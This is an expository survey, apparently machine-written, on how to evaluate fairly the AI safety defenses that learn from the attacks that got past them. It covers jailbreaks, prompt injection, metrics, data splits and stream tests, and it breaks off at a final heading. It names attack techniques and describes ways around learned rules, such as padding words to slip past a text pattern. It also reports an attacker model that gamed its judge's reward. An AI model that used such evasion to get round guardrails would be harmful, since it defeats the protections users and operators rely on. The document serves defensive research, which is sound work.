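# Fair comparison of safety defenses that learn from their own deployment data

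## How defenses learn after release, and why their scores are hard to compare

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually add safety defenses, which are software and instructions meant to stop the model from giving harmful answers or taking harmful actions. Most of these defenses are static, meaning they stay fixed after release. A learning defense collects data from its own operation, especially the attacks that got past it, and uses that data to retrain a classifier, write a new rule or add to a memory. Its score on a safety test therefore depends on when it is tested and on the inputs it has already processed.

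The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), defines jailbreaking as using prompts that bypass a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. An attacker might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or write the request in an encoding that its safety training did not cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes both techniques in its taxonomy of attacks. Prompt injection inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. The user may type them, or a third party may plant them in a web page or an email that the model later processes. Such instructions could make an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker.

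A guardrail classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, that checks each request, and often each answer, and blocks those it classes as unsafe. It can miss attacks that look unlike its training examples, and NIST warns that it may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors. *Rapid Response* (2024) was an early proposal to update a classifier after release by watching for new jailbreaks and retraining on a few examples of each. Fine-tuning a classifier this way substantially reduced attack success, even on jailbreaks unlike the examples, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

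### One update cycle

In each cycle, the operator first logs requests, answers and the defense's verdicts. The log doesn't show which requests were attacks, so the operator has to label the defense's failures: the attacks that got through and, if the operator looks for them, the legitimate requests that the defense blocked. Staff can do this, or a second model can act as judge. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, have a language model rate each answer for harm from 1 to 10 and count 7 or more as a successful attack. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, look for refusals instead. When the protected model's answer contains one of 208 refusal phrases, their system treats the request as harmful and strengthens the refusal. This makes sense against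 an attacker who keeps rewording a rejected prompt, but a harmless request that was wrongly refused can also enter the data as an attack.

The system or its engineers use the labeled failures to build a candidate, which is a proposed new version of the defense. The candidate then goes through a gate, the test that determines whether it replaces the current version. A thorough gate tests the candidate on the new attack, older attacks and legitimate requests. If the candidate passes, the operator deploys it and the cycle starts again. If it fails, the current version stays in place while the team repairs the candidate or drops it.

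Gates vary in practice. The system in *From static to adaptive* (2025) holds new examples in a short-term store that its detector does not consult, and moves only novel attacks and high-quality examples into long-term memory. Hu and Hooi check each new rule for duplicates and cap the rules at four per type of attack, but do not test the rule on legitimate requests before adding it. Even a strict gate relies on a finite sample, so a candidate can pass by luck. A false promotion is the deployment of a candidate that passed this way but is no better than the version it replaces.

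An update can alter four parts of a defense:

- Model weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, retrain a small share of a classifier's weights when unfamiliar prompts arrive.
- Stored examples. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes knowledge bases of jailbreak material that the system extends on a schedule, for instance weekly.
- Written rules. Hu and Hooi store instructions of the form "if the request uses this disguise, refuse in this way".
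- Prompts. Kaneko and colleagues place a small model in front of the protected one to rewrite every incoming prompt, and they update the rewriter as attacks come in.

These categories overlap. The rewriter changes prompts, but each update to it is a change of weights.

### What a score can describe

Let $S_t$ stand for the state of a defense at time $t$: its weights, stored examples, rules and prompts taken together. Let $B_t$ be the data it gathers between $t$ and $t+1$, and $U$ the update rule. Then

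$$S_{t+1} = U(S_t, B_t).$$

Hu and Hooi write their system almost this way, as $R_{t+1} = U(R_t, r_{new})$, where $R_t$ is the collection of rules and $r_{new}$ is the newest rule. The collection starts empty and doesn't change when no attack succeeds. If a defense has a gate, the gate is part of $U$, which builds a candidate from $S_t$ and $B_t$, then returns the candidate if it passes and $S_t$ otherwise. For a static defense, $U$ always returns $S_t$. A frozen copy is a learning defense whose updates the experimenter has switched off at a stated point so that it can serve as a control.

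The data $B_t$ depend on the state $S_t$, since a defense can learn only from its own failures. Two learning defenses that face identical traffic will collect different failures and become less alike over time.

The simplest thing to compare is a single version, $S_t$, which a tester can treat like any other fixed program. *EvoDefense* (2026) comes close to testing a single version. Its guard model learns during training, but its weights are frozen during the evaluation, and the examples stored in training aren't used. The system still adapts somewhat during the evaluation because it carries its most recent failures forward as context.

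A comparison may instead concern the update procedure $U$ itself, meaning how good the versions are that $U$ produces from a given starting state and given data. A good score for one version does not settle this, because the version may have been good before any updates. Kaneko and colleagues separate the effect of the initial defense from the effect of its updates by testing their rewriter with online learning off and on. Against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, the unprotected model had a harmfulness score of 0.67 from Llama Guard, a guardrail classifier (lower is better). The score was 0.40 with the rewriter but no online learning, and 0.23 with both. More than half of the total improvement was therefore present before the defense learned anything from the attack.

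The broadest thing a comparison can evaluate is the whole service, including the staff who find new attacks, confirm labels and step in when an update fails. For example, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the guardrail of the Chinese company Sangfor starts an update only after staff confirm the threat. A customer may not care which part of the service makes it effective, but a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm learns well needs to find out, because a strong team can make up for a weak update rule.

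### The metrics and the data splits

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It is hard to decide what counts as a success. Hu and Hooi report two versions of the rate. The first counts every answer that contains no phrase from a refusal list, and the second counts answers that a language model rates at 7 or more for harm. For an undefended Qwen2.5-7B model under DeepInception, a role-play attack, the first version gives 78.0% and the second gives 14.6%.

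The choice between the phrase list and the judge can even reverse a ranking. Self-reminder, a baseline defense, was tested on Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests with code. Adding the defense lowered attack success from 24.0% to 13.4% as measured by the phrase list, but raised it from 5.1% to 8.0% as measured by the judge. The list includes words such as "legally" and "creativity", so a harmful answer that contains one of them is counted as a refusal. Hu and Hooi treat the judge's figure as primary and, as a precaution, use a different model for the labels that drive learning.

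A defense that blocks every request has an attack success rate of 0%, but it makes the system useless. Its over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks, is 100%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) therefore minimizes attack success while requiring a minimum level of useful work. NIST recommends plotting such measures together. One defense is then clearly better than another only if it improves one rate without worsening the other, and many pairs of defenses will have no clear winner.

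Some studies compress both kinds of error into one number, F1. With harmful requests as the class to detect, let $TP$ be the harmful requests that the defense blocks, $FN$ the harmful ones it misses and $FP$ the legitimate ones it blocks. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

An F1 score of 1 means no errors, but F1 depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests. On 100 attacks and 100 legitimate requests, its F1 is 0.92. On 100 attacks and 1,900 legitimate requests, which is closer to ordinary traffic, its F1 is 0.63. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore weak evidence of which defense is better.

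Testers also have to keep the data used for learning separate from the data used for scoring. A defense, or its engineers, may learn from the development split. The validation split is for choosing among candidates, so a gate uses it. Testers use the test split only for the final score, never for learning or selection. Names differ between papers. Kaneko and colleagues, for example, train on 39,000 harmful-task examples, hold out a further set that they call the development set, and evaluate on 2,000. When test questions leak into training, scores rise without any real gain, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as data contamination.

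A defense that keeps learning during a test makes it hard to separate development data from test data. Hu and Hooi address this by having the defense answer each prompt using only rules learned from earlier failures. The score is then valid for that one pass. Afterwards, those prompts are development data and can't be used to test the updated version.

### Ten attacks, three scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of test can change the result. Ten attacks arrive one at a time, two from each of five families, A to E. A family is a group of attacks that share one technique but differ in wording or target. The learning defense starts with no knowledge and blocks a whole family as soon as one attack from it has succeeded. The static defense blocks only families A, B and C throughout.

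| Test | Learning defense: attack success rate | Static defense: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The ten attacks, scored as they arrive | 50% | 40% |
| The same ten, replayed after learning | 0% | 40% |
| The first attack from a sixth family | 100% | 100% |

The learning defense loses the first test, wins the second and ties the third. All the figures are correct. The 50% includes the one successful attack per family that the defense learns from. The 0% shows that the defense retains what it learned, and the 100% shows that this knowledge does not carry over to a technique it has not seen.

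The 50% also depends on the stream, the ordered sequence of requests that the defense receives. With ten attacks per family instead of two, the same defense would let through one in ten and score 10%. If the operator installed updates only after all ten original attacks had arrived, the defense would score 100%.

Hu and Hooi fed each attack family to the defense separately, starting from an empty memory. In a run on Gemini with batches of 20, attacks succeeded in the first batch, but their success rate was near zero from the second batch on. Across three models and four families, the attack success rate, as scored by the judge, averaged between 0.1% and 3.5% over the whole stream. Their source of harmful requests holds 520 prompts. If a defense failed on all of the first 20 prompts and none of the rest, the average attack success rate would be 3.8% over 520 prompts and 20% over 100. The low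 averages are real, but they were measured on long streams of a single technique.

### What a fair comparison requires

NIST calls results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. Four requirements would solve much of this problem for learning defenses.

Competing defenses need equal tuning budgets, counting all the data, computation, model calls and human work spent on improving each one. Tuning can improve static defenses too. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) treats the choice of safety prompts and filter settings around a fixed model as a search problem, and an off-the-shelf optimizer found good combinations much faster than an exhaustive search. If a team spends weeks updating its own defense but runs the rival on default settings, the gap between the two defenses' scores may reflect unequal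 tuning rather than a better defense.

A fair comparison also needs shared splits, meaning that every defense gets the same learning set, the same selection set and the same final test set. If the data arrives as a stream, every defense must also see it in the same order. This is hard to arrange when defenses learn from different sources. *GuardrailAgent* uses newly published jailbreak material as well as its own feedback, so a rival that learns only from its own traffic has less information.

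Testers must then attack the updated version. Replaying old attacks only tests whether the defense stops attacks it has already seen, but a real opponent can study the new rules and look for a way around them. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted for the particular defense being tested, are closer to what such an opponent would do. NIST asks researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves.

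Finally, developers should disclose the candidates they rejected. If a team builds twenty candidates and reports only the best validation score, that score reflects both quality and luck, and readers cannot tell how much is luck.

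## Tests that replay known attacks before and after an update

The simplest test of an update is to replay attacks. The tester shows a defense a few examples of an attack, lets it update, and then scores the old and new versions on other examples. If $T$ is a fixed set of test attacks and $\mathrm{ASR}(S, T)$ is their success rate against a defense in state $S$, the gain from one update is

$$G(T) = \mathrm{ASR}(S_t, T) - \mathrm{ASR}(S_{t+1}, T).$$

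Both terms use the same attacks, so the gain cannot come from an easier test, but it depends heavily on how closely $T$ resembles the examples.

### A few examples and many variants

*Rapid Response* (2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, an early version of this design for jailbreaks. The benchmark covers six attack strategies, including Cipher, which encodes the harmful request, and Crescendo, which steers a conversation toward a forbidden topic over several turns. Each strategy has three sets of attacks: one for the defense to learn from, one to test it on the same forms of the strategy, and one to test it on an unseen variant. For Cipher, the seen forms were the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes, and the unseen variant was Morse code. Each set used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and no request appeared in more than one set.

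The defense saw 1, 5 or 25 successful examples of each strategy. Since one example is very little to train on, the researchers had a language model summarize the strategy behind an example and then write a similar prompt for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts per strategy. Some failed, including a Cipher attempt that decoded to a muddled question about how to ensure secure access to a network.

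Five update methods then worked from these examples and variants, along with harmless prompts:

- A language model writes text patterns (regular expressions) that match the attacks.
- Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a guardrail classifier, Llama Guard 2.
- A simple statistical classifier learns from embeddings, which are numerical representations of a prompt's meaning.
- The guardrail classifier receives the five most similar known attacks as examples alongside each new prompt.
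- A language model writes a short reminder that the system appends to the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning did best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on seen forms and 93.6% on unseen variants across three protected models. The text patterns cut the rate more than fifteenfold on seen forms, but lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than fine-tuning did.

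The ranking depended on the amount of generated data, so a benchmark that generated less would have had a different winner. With no generated variants, 12% of attacks got past the fine-tuned classifier, and the appended reminder did better. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, that share fell to about 1.3%, while the reminder barely improved.

The researchers measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT, after it had been filtered for inappropriate content. Fine-tuning raised refusals the least of the five methods. However, the fine-tuned classifier had also trained on harmless WildChat prompts, which the researchers acknowledge may partly explain the result. The classifier's over-refusal rate on other legitimate traffic could be higher.

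The "unseen" attacks were also fairly close to the seen ones. Morse code is a new cipher, but having learned from examples of two other ciphers helps a defense handle it. All six strategies appear in the learning set, so the 93.6% applies only to new variants of known techniques.

### Updating the rivals as well

Yang and colleagues compared AdaptiveGuard, a classifier built on GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, with two versions of Llama Guard that have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. All three received the same new attack prompts and the same kind of weight update. The researchers also tested each one without updates.

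The test had ten waves, one per attack. Every wave started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), so what a model learned from one attack could not affect how it handled the next. For each attack, the researchers held out 50 unsafe prompts and fed the remaining 50 or so to the model one at a time, updating it after each.

AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on the held-out prompts after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38), and Llama Guard after a median of 4 (range 4 to 44). AdaptiveGuard needed only 2 updates for attacks that wrap the request in a fixed template, such as AIM and SmartGPT. All the models adapted more slowly to Base64 encoding and translation into Zulu, and their detection rates on these attacks often leveled off at a lower level.

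The baselines received the new data, but the comparison still favored AdaptiveGuard in two ways. Its initial training had included 17,176 prompts from a jailbreak collection, which taught it to recognize unusual inputs. The test also used only the 992 of 1,050 jailbreak prompts that AdaptiveGuard's own detector flagged as unfamiliar. The other 58 would not have triggered an update in deployment, so the test measures how fast a model learns once AdaptiveGuard has detected the attack.

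Yang and colleagues also checked whether the updates damaged performance on 954 ordinary prompts (314 safe and 640 unsafe). AdaptiveGuard kept a median F1 of 85%, against 80% for the larger Llama Guard, and its score moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. This stability suggests that the updates did little damage. The five-point lead is weaker evidence that AdaptiveGuard is the better classifier, because it had trained on another part of the dataset that supplied these prompts.

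The level of the scores is also less impressive than it looks. If unsafe prompts are the class to detect, a classifier that blocked all 954 prompts would score

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} \approx 0.80.$$

In a side experiment, the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of a small share of them. The updated model detected every held-out attack and had an F1 of 80% in every wave, which is about what a model that blocks everything would get. A separate over-refusal rate would show whether the model was blocking everything. The safe prompts are also ordinary text, so learning to block everything written in Zulu would not lower a model's score on this test.

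Starting from the same checkpoint for each attack makes the attacks comparable, but a deployed guardrail is not reset between attacks. Yang and colleagues therefore also ran one copy of AdaptiveGuard through all ten attacks in sequence. It detected every held-out prompt. When they stopped training on each attack at 95% detection, average detection was 98%, with 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu. They describe scoring the model on the test set of the attack it was learning, so it is unclear whether the model still caught the first attack after learning the tenth.

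### Separating the learned rules from the rest of the system

A replay test can also make the effect of a static component look like the result of learning. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) reports a mean attack success rate of 0.27% for the Self-Improving Safety Framework over five trials. Each trial started with no rules and used the 520 prompts of AdvBench. The system wrote about 240 rules per trial and wrongly blocked 4.38% of harmless requests.

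The framework has two layers of defense. The first checks each prompt against the learned rules, which are either text patterns or similarity thresholds. If the prompt passes, the protected model writes an answer, and the second layer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks that answer before the user sees it. If GPT-4o judges the answer harmful, the system withholds it and has another model write a new rule.

Learning and scoring used the same 520 prompts, which is acceptable for a single pass, as in Hu and Hooi's tests. The GPT-4o layer is a bigger problem because it was there from the first prompt, does not learn, and catches most of what the rules miss. Slater acknowledges that the attack success rate would stay low with the rules switched off. The main benefit of the rules is speed, since checking them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, while a GPT-4o check takes about a second.

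The study also uses GPT-4o to measure its results. Slater validated it on 200 harmful prompts with simulated harmful answers and 200 harmless exchanges. It caught every harmful case and wrongly flagged 8 harmless ones. Simulated answers may be easier to classify than a real model's partial or ambiguous answers. If GPT-4o overlooks some type of harm, the same error can weaken the defense and distort its score, so a second judge would have been a useful check.

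A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about learning. The system learned from the first 260 prompts and wrote 159 rules. Slater then froze the rules and tested them on the other 260 prompts. The rules blocked 178 of them, or 68.5%. GPT-4o caught another 81, and one got through. On their own, the learned rules would have let 31.5% of the new prompts reach the protected model, far more than 0.27%. Only 45 of the 159 rules matched any new prompt.

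Slater compares the full system with Llama Guard 4, a static classifier that missed 7.88% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 43.08% of harmless ones. A comparison with the GPT-4o check alone would have been the natural way to isolate the value of learning.

### Seen techniques, unseen techniques and a trained attacker

A single replay score can hide large differences between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report three groups of attacks separately in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. Their system, EvoSafety, alternates between training an attacking model and a defending model. The attacker draws on a library of "skills", programs and descriptions extracted from published jailbreaks. The defender looks up similar past attacks in a memory and writes a short safety instruction that goes before the user's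 prompt.

The first group of tests uses Jailbreak-R1, whose techniques were not in the training library, while the second uses CodeAttack and GPTFuzz, whose techniques were in it. The third uses the attacker that trained alongside the defense. Every test prompt had already succeeded against the undefended model. The table compares the defense's attack success rates with those of TriPlay-RL, the strongest baseline overall. Each rate is an average over three protected models, calculated from the published results.

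| Attacks | TriPlay-RL | EvoSafety | EvoSafety with added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique not in training | 26.1% | 18.1% | 12.2% |
| Technique in training | 17.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Attacker trained alongside the defense | 16.0% | 10.3% | 9.2% |

EvoSafety is ahead in every row, but its lead is largest on techniques it trained on. Zhang and colleagues report an overall average of 11.6%, which describes none of the three cases well. For an operator who expects new techniques, the 18.1% is the relevant figure.

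For the version in the last column, the researchers added "current adversarial prompts" to the memory without retraining the model. Once the defense has stored prompts from Jailbreak-R1, that technique is no longer unseen, so the score of 12.2% measures recall of recent attacks. Such recall is useful, but it belongs in a separate row from generalization.

The trained attacker is also a weaker test than it may seem. In each round, Zhang and colleagues train the attacker first and then train the defense against it. The final test therefore uses the last attacker, which was never trained against the final defense.

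Training and evaluation also shared a judge. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail classifier, supplied the training reward and decided whether attacks succeeded in the evaluation. When the researchers added GPT-4.1 as a second judge for the attacking model, its average success rate fell from 92.8% to 86.3%. The defense results have only one figure per test. Training can exploit a judge, as happened with an early version of the attacker, whose reward kept rising while its prompts drifted away from the harmful request they were supposed to carry.

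EvoSafety's harmless test questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. The defense barely reduced performance on either set. But few of these questions resemble an attack, and the harmless training examples also came from GSM8K. A better test of over-refusal would include legitimate questions about security or medicine.

Zhang and colleagues also measured attack success before and after an update that continued training on skills from attack methods they had kept out of the initial training. Against those methods, the attack success rate on the largest protected model fell from 12.54% to 2.31%. Against the methods from the first phase, it stayed about the same, at 3.80% before and 3.64% after, so the update did not cause the defense to forget the earlier attacks in this test.

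### Four ways to split the data

Randomly splitting prompts into a learning set and a test set is rarely enough, because attacks come in related groups. A prompt in one set can share a technique, a harmful request, an author or a time period with a prompt in the other, and any of these may let a defense pass the test without learning the ability the tester wanted to measure.

A split by attack family puts all examples of one technique in either the training set or the test set. Without it, a defense can appear to have generalized when it has only recognized a template's wording. Malware detection has the same problem. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) warn in *TESSERACT* that even one variant of a malware family in the training set may let a classifier identify many others in the test set. The production defense Persona Guardrail splits by attack campaign, which applies a similar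 idea to groups of related attempts.

The underlying harmful requests should also be split so that none appears in both the learning set and the test set. If the learning set contains a request for bomb instructions inside one role-play and the test set contains the same request inside another, a classifier could block the second prompt because it has memorized the topic, even if it has learned nothing about role-play attacks. *Rapid Response* and Yang and colleagues both avoid this by using different requests for learning and testing. Paraphrases of a request should all go in the same set.

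Splitting by source accounts for the writing habits of the people or models that wrote a dataset. In Slater's study, for example, one request for self-harm instructions got through when text patterns were disabled. Slater notes that a pattern written for an identity-theft prompt would have stopped it, because both prompts ask how to "avoid detection". A rule that exploits such repeated phrasing may do well on the rest of AdvBench and poorly on prompts from elsewhere.

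*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits its data by source, reserving entire benchmarks for testing. It trains classifiers to monitor computer-use agents, AI systems that operate files, browsers and command lines. It searches research papers for new threats and turns them into tasks. An agent, OpenClaw, then attempts the tasks, and the classifier trains on complete records of its actions. Errors on an internal validation set guide the next round of training data, so that set becomes less independent with each use. BraveGuard does not use the external benchmarks to choose model versions, tune prompts or find difficult cases.

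One of these benchmarks, *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), contains 2,653 tasks in which each step looks legitimate but the sequence causes harm. BraveGuard did not train on these tasks, but the two projects share assumptions about what an attack looks like. Both build tasks from individually plausible steps, the AgentHazard test uses OpenClaw, as BraveGuard's training does, and seven of AgentHazard's nine authors also worked on BraveGuard.

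Results on other benchmarks vary widely. One BraveGuard classifier had an accuracy of 83.65% on a difficult subset of AgentHazard, 86.4% on ATBench-500, which has a different format, 67.4% on ASSE-Safety, and 57.8% on R-Judge. A general-purpose Llama model that missed no unsafe records reached 53.7% on R-Judge. The ATBench-500 result suggests that BraveGuard learned more than the style of its own data, but the R-Judge result shows that relying on one reserved benchmark is risky.

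The AgentHazard score also doesn't show how often the classifier raised false alarms. The published accuracy, recall and F1 are consistent with a test set of 195 unsafe and 68 safe records, in which the classifier wrongly flagged 26 of the safe ones, or 38%. Flagging every record would have given an accuracy of 74%. That baseline is useful context for the paper's main comparison, in which existing guardrail classifiers averaged 38.79% and those trained with BraveGuard averaged 82.38%. The existing classifiers had not trained on BraveGuard's data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method.

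An internal comparison is more informative about the update loop because it keeps the same starting model. Accuracy was 58.34% with a fixed, hand-written list of threats, 74.82% with threats found in recent papers, and 83.65% with the full loop. Each round of the loop also adds training records, so part of the last gain may come from the extra data.

The strongest precedent for splitting by date again comes from malware research. Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When the training and test sets both mixed apps from all periods, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Random mixing had let the classifiers train on malware families that did not yet exist at the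 time the training data was supposed to represent.

The harmless examples have to come from the same periods as the attacks. If the malware is older than the legitimate apps, a classifier may learn to tell old software from new by the programming functions it uses. A prompt classifier could likewise learn to tell old prompts from new if its attacks are recent and its harmless prompts come from old chat logs. Defenses that retrain still need tests that follow date order. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time, which is a reason to test a learning defense over several periods.

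BraveGuard has only a partial date split. Its search covered papers published up to January 1, 2026, so it could not have included AgentHazard, which appeared that April, but it could have included R-Judge, which dates from 2024. Feng, Du and colleagues allow the list of threats to draw on benchmark papers, but not on the test items or their labels. Pretrained models inside a defense may also have seen the test prompts during training. GPT-4o, which checks answers in Slater's system, appeared in 2024, a year after AdvBench.

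None of the five studies makes all four splits:

| Study | Attack family | Harmful request | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rapid Response* | New variants of known families | Separate | Shared | No split |
| Yang and colleagues | Shared | Separate | Shared | No split |
| Slater, frozen-rule test | Shared | Separate | Shared | No split |
| Zhang and colleagues | Separate for one group of tests | Different datasets | Different datasets | No split |
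| Feng, Du and colleagues | Overlap possible | Different benchmarks | Different benchmarks | Cutoff for papers only |

The right split between training and test attacks depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether a known attack still works can test on new prompts from the same attack family. A claim about future attacks requires test attacks from at least a new family and a later date, which leaves fewer test cases and usually gives a worse score.

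### An attacker who never responds

Even with a perfect split, replayed attacks don't adapt to the defense. One of Slater's learned rules looks for a word such as "crack" or "hack" within 20 characters of "passwords". Replayed prompts that fit this pattern will fail every time, but a person whose prompt fails can put a longer phrase between the two words and try again. The replay score doesn't account for such retries.

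Some attacks in these tests were adaptive when researchers created them. PAIR, one of the six strategies in RapidResponseBench, rewrites a prompt repeatedly until it works, but the benchmark's test set contains the finished prompts, so PAIR cannot react to the update. *Rapid Response* acknowledges that attackers who know how the defense updates may design attacks to exploit it. Slater suggests that an attacker could also provoke the system into writing overly broad rules that block legitimate users. Neither study tests these attacks.

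Replay tests are most informative when a defense fails them. A defense that cannot stop new examples of an attack it has just learned from is not ready for deployment. If it does stop them, a persistent attacker would probably still succeed more often than the test measured.

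## Tests on a continuing stream of attacks

In a stream test, the tester sends requests one after another, lets the defense update along the way, and counts every successful attack. The count includes attacks that succeed before an update takes effect, when the defense has not yet learned to stop them. Replay tests leave out this period.

### Scoring before learning

The basic rule is to score each request before the defense may learn from it. When request $x_t$ arrives, the defense handles it in its current state $S_t$, and the tester records $y_t = 1$ if the attack succeeds and $y_t = 0$ if it fails. Only then may the defense use the outcome to move to $S_{t+1}$. After $T$ attacks, the cumulative attack success rate is

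$$C_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t.$$

Researchers in online learning call this prequential, or test-then-learn, evaluation. If no request repeats, each one is new to the defense when the tester scores it, so the tester can use the same stream for both learning and testing.

The rule restricts only the defense's own memory, so engineers who adjust a threshold after one run still need a fresh stream for the next run.

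The score also depends on the order in which attacks arrive. Take the ten attacks and the learning defense from the earlier example, but suppose the operator installs updates after every second attack. If the attacks arrive as A, A, B, B and so on, both attacks from each family get through before the next update, so the attack success rate is 100%. If they arrive as A, B, C, D, E, A, B, C, D, E, only the first five get through, and the rate is 50%.

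In real systems, the order of prompts also affects how often a defense can use what it has learned. Le and colleagues published part of the rule library that their system built on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The system had retrieved one rule 303 times, which was about prompts that invoke a fictional "Developer Mode" without restrictions. If the first such prompt had come near the end of the stream, the system would have had few chances to use the rule.

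Testing each attack family separately, as Hu and Hooi did, makes learning easier. Their system labels each prompt by its type of attack and looks up at most two rules, starting with those that have the same label. Once it has stored a rule for the family, it has a rule for the type of every later prompt in that stream. A mixed stream would also test whether the system picks the right label among many, so the near-zero attack success after the first batch may not hold for mixed traffic.

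### Self-Evolving Defense against two persistent attackers

Self-Evolving Defense, which Le and colleagues released in September 2026, protects AI agents with a library of written security policies. Each policy lists warning signs and how to respond to them. Before the agent starts a task, the system adds up to three relevant policies to the agent's instructions, along with the more general policies above them in the library. After the agent completes the task, a judge reads the full record. If the judge finds harm, the system stores the episode and writes or refines a policy.

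The library starts empty on each benchmark. The system writes to memory only after the judge has scored a finished episode, so a successful attack can change the memory only for later episodes. The judge is a separate call to the same model that runs the agent, and it has no access to the benchmark's labels. A different grader produces the published scores.

In the hardest tests, two automated attackers tried to obtain harmful answers to HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo discovers jailbreak strategies as it goes, and X-Teaming attacks over several turns of a conversation. Both rewrite their prompts based on the defended agent's answers, with a fixed number of queries per harmful request. The table shows the share of requests on which they succeeded. The "best static" column gives the lowest success rate among four static defenses.

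| Agent model | Attacker | Undefended | Best static | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

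On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the learning defense cut attack success to less than a quarter of the rate under the best static defense. Its lead was much smaller on models that were already harder to attack. On GLM-5.2, the lead against X-Teaming was 1.6 percentage points, or about five of HarmBench's 320 test requests.

The 17.8% includes attacks that succeeded while the library was empty or nearly empty. In one run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10. It succeeded on the earliest requests, before the system had any policies, and on only a few isolated requests later. The successful attacks took a median of 11.5 rounds of rewriting, compared with 3 against the undefended agent.

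### How much of the gain needed continued learning

A defense may learn everything useful in the first few dozen requests, so a low score at the end of a stream does not show that it still needs to learn. To test this, Le and colleagues ran a frozen copy, whose memory stopped changing after the first 100 requests, while X-Teaming kept attacking. They used GLM-5.2 as the agent, so these figures do not directly explain the DeepSeek results.

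Cumulative attack success was 23.4% for the undefended agent, 13.4% for the frozen copy and 9.4% for the version that kept learning. The version that kept learning therefore reduced attack success by 14.0 percentage points. The frozen copy achieved 10.0 of those points (71%), and the other 4.0 (29%) required continued learning.

These shares understate the value of learning after the freeze, because the cumulative rates include the first 100 requests, when both copies were still learning. The three rates correspond to 75, 43 and 30 successful attacks out of 320 requests. If the two copies had the same results up to the freeze, the whole difference of 13 successes arose in the last 220 requests, a gap of 5.9 percentage points over those requests. In that case, continued learning prevented at least 30% of the successes that the frozen copy allowed after the freeze.

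The choice of freezing point also affects the result. A copy frozen after 20 requests would probably have done worse, making continued learning look more beneficial. Testing copies frozen at different points would show where the benefit levels off. In this test, the attacker and the benchmark stayed the same throughout, so the first 100 requests were good preparation for the rest.

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the case where the frozen copy has had no exposure to the attack method. Their guard stores each attack pattern with a description of similar requests that it should allow. They built its memory from five attack methods, then sent it a stream that used a sixth. The frozen copy started with the same memory. Each HarmBench stream mixed 320 harmful requests with 320 harmless counterparts, and each stream from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents,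 had 176 of each.

The table shows five of the twelve streams. The first figure in each cell is for the frozen copy, and the second is for the learning version in the last part of the stream.

| New attack and benchmark | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewriting), HarmBench | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% |
| PAP (persuasion), HarmBench | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
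| FlipAttack (altered text), HarmBench | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% |
| PAP (persuasion), AgentHarm | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |
| ReNeLLM (nested instructions), AgentHarm | 31.2% → 1.8% | 7.4% → 13.0% |

Continued learning helped a lot against some new attacks but barely helped against PAIR on HarmBench, where the older memories worked about as well. Over-refusal rose on 11 of the 12 streams. On AgentHarm, learning to resist persuasion more than tripled the share of legitimate tasks that the guard blocked, which attack success rates alone would not show.

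### Rivals that receive the same failures

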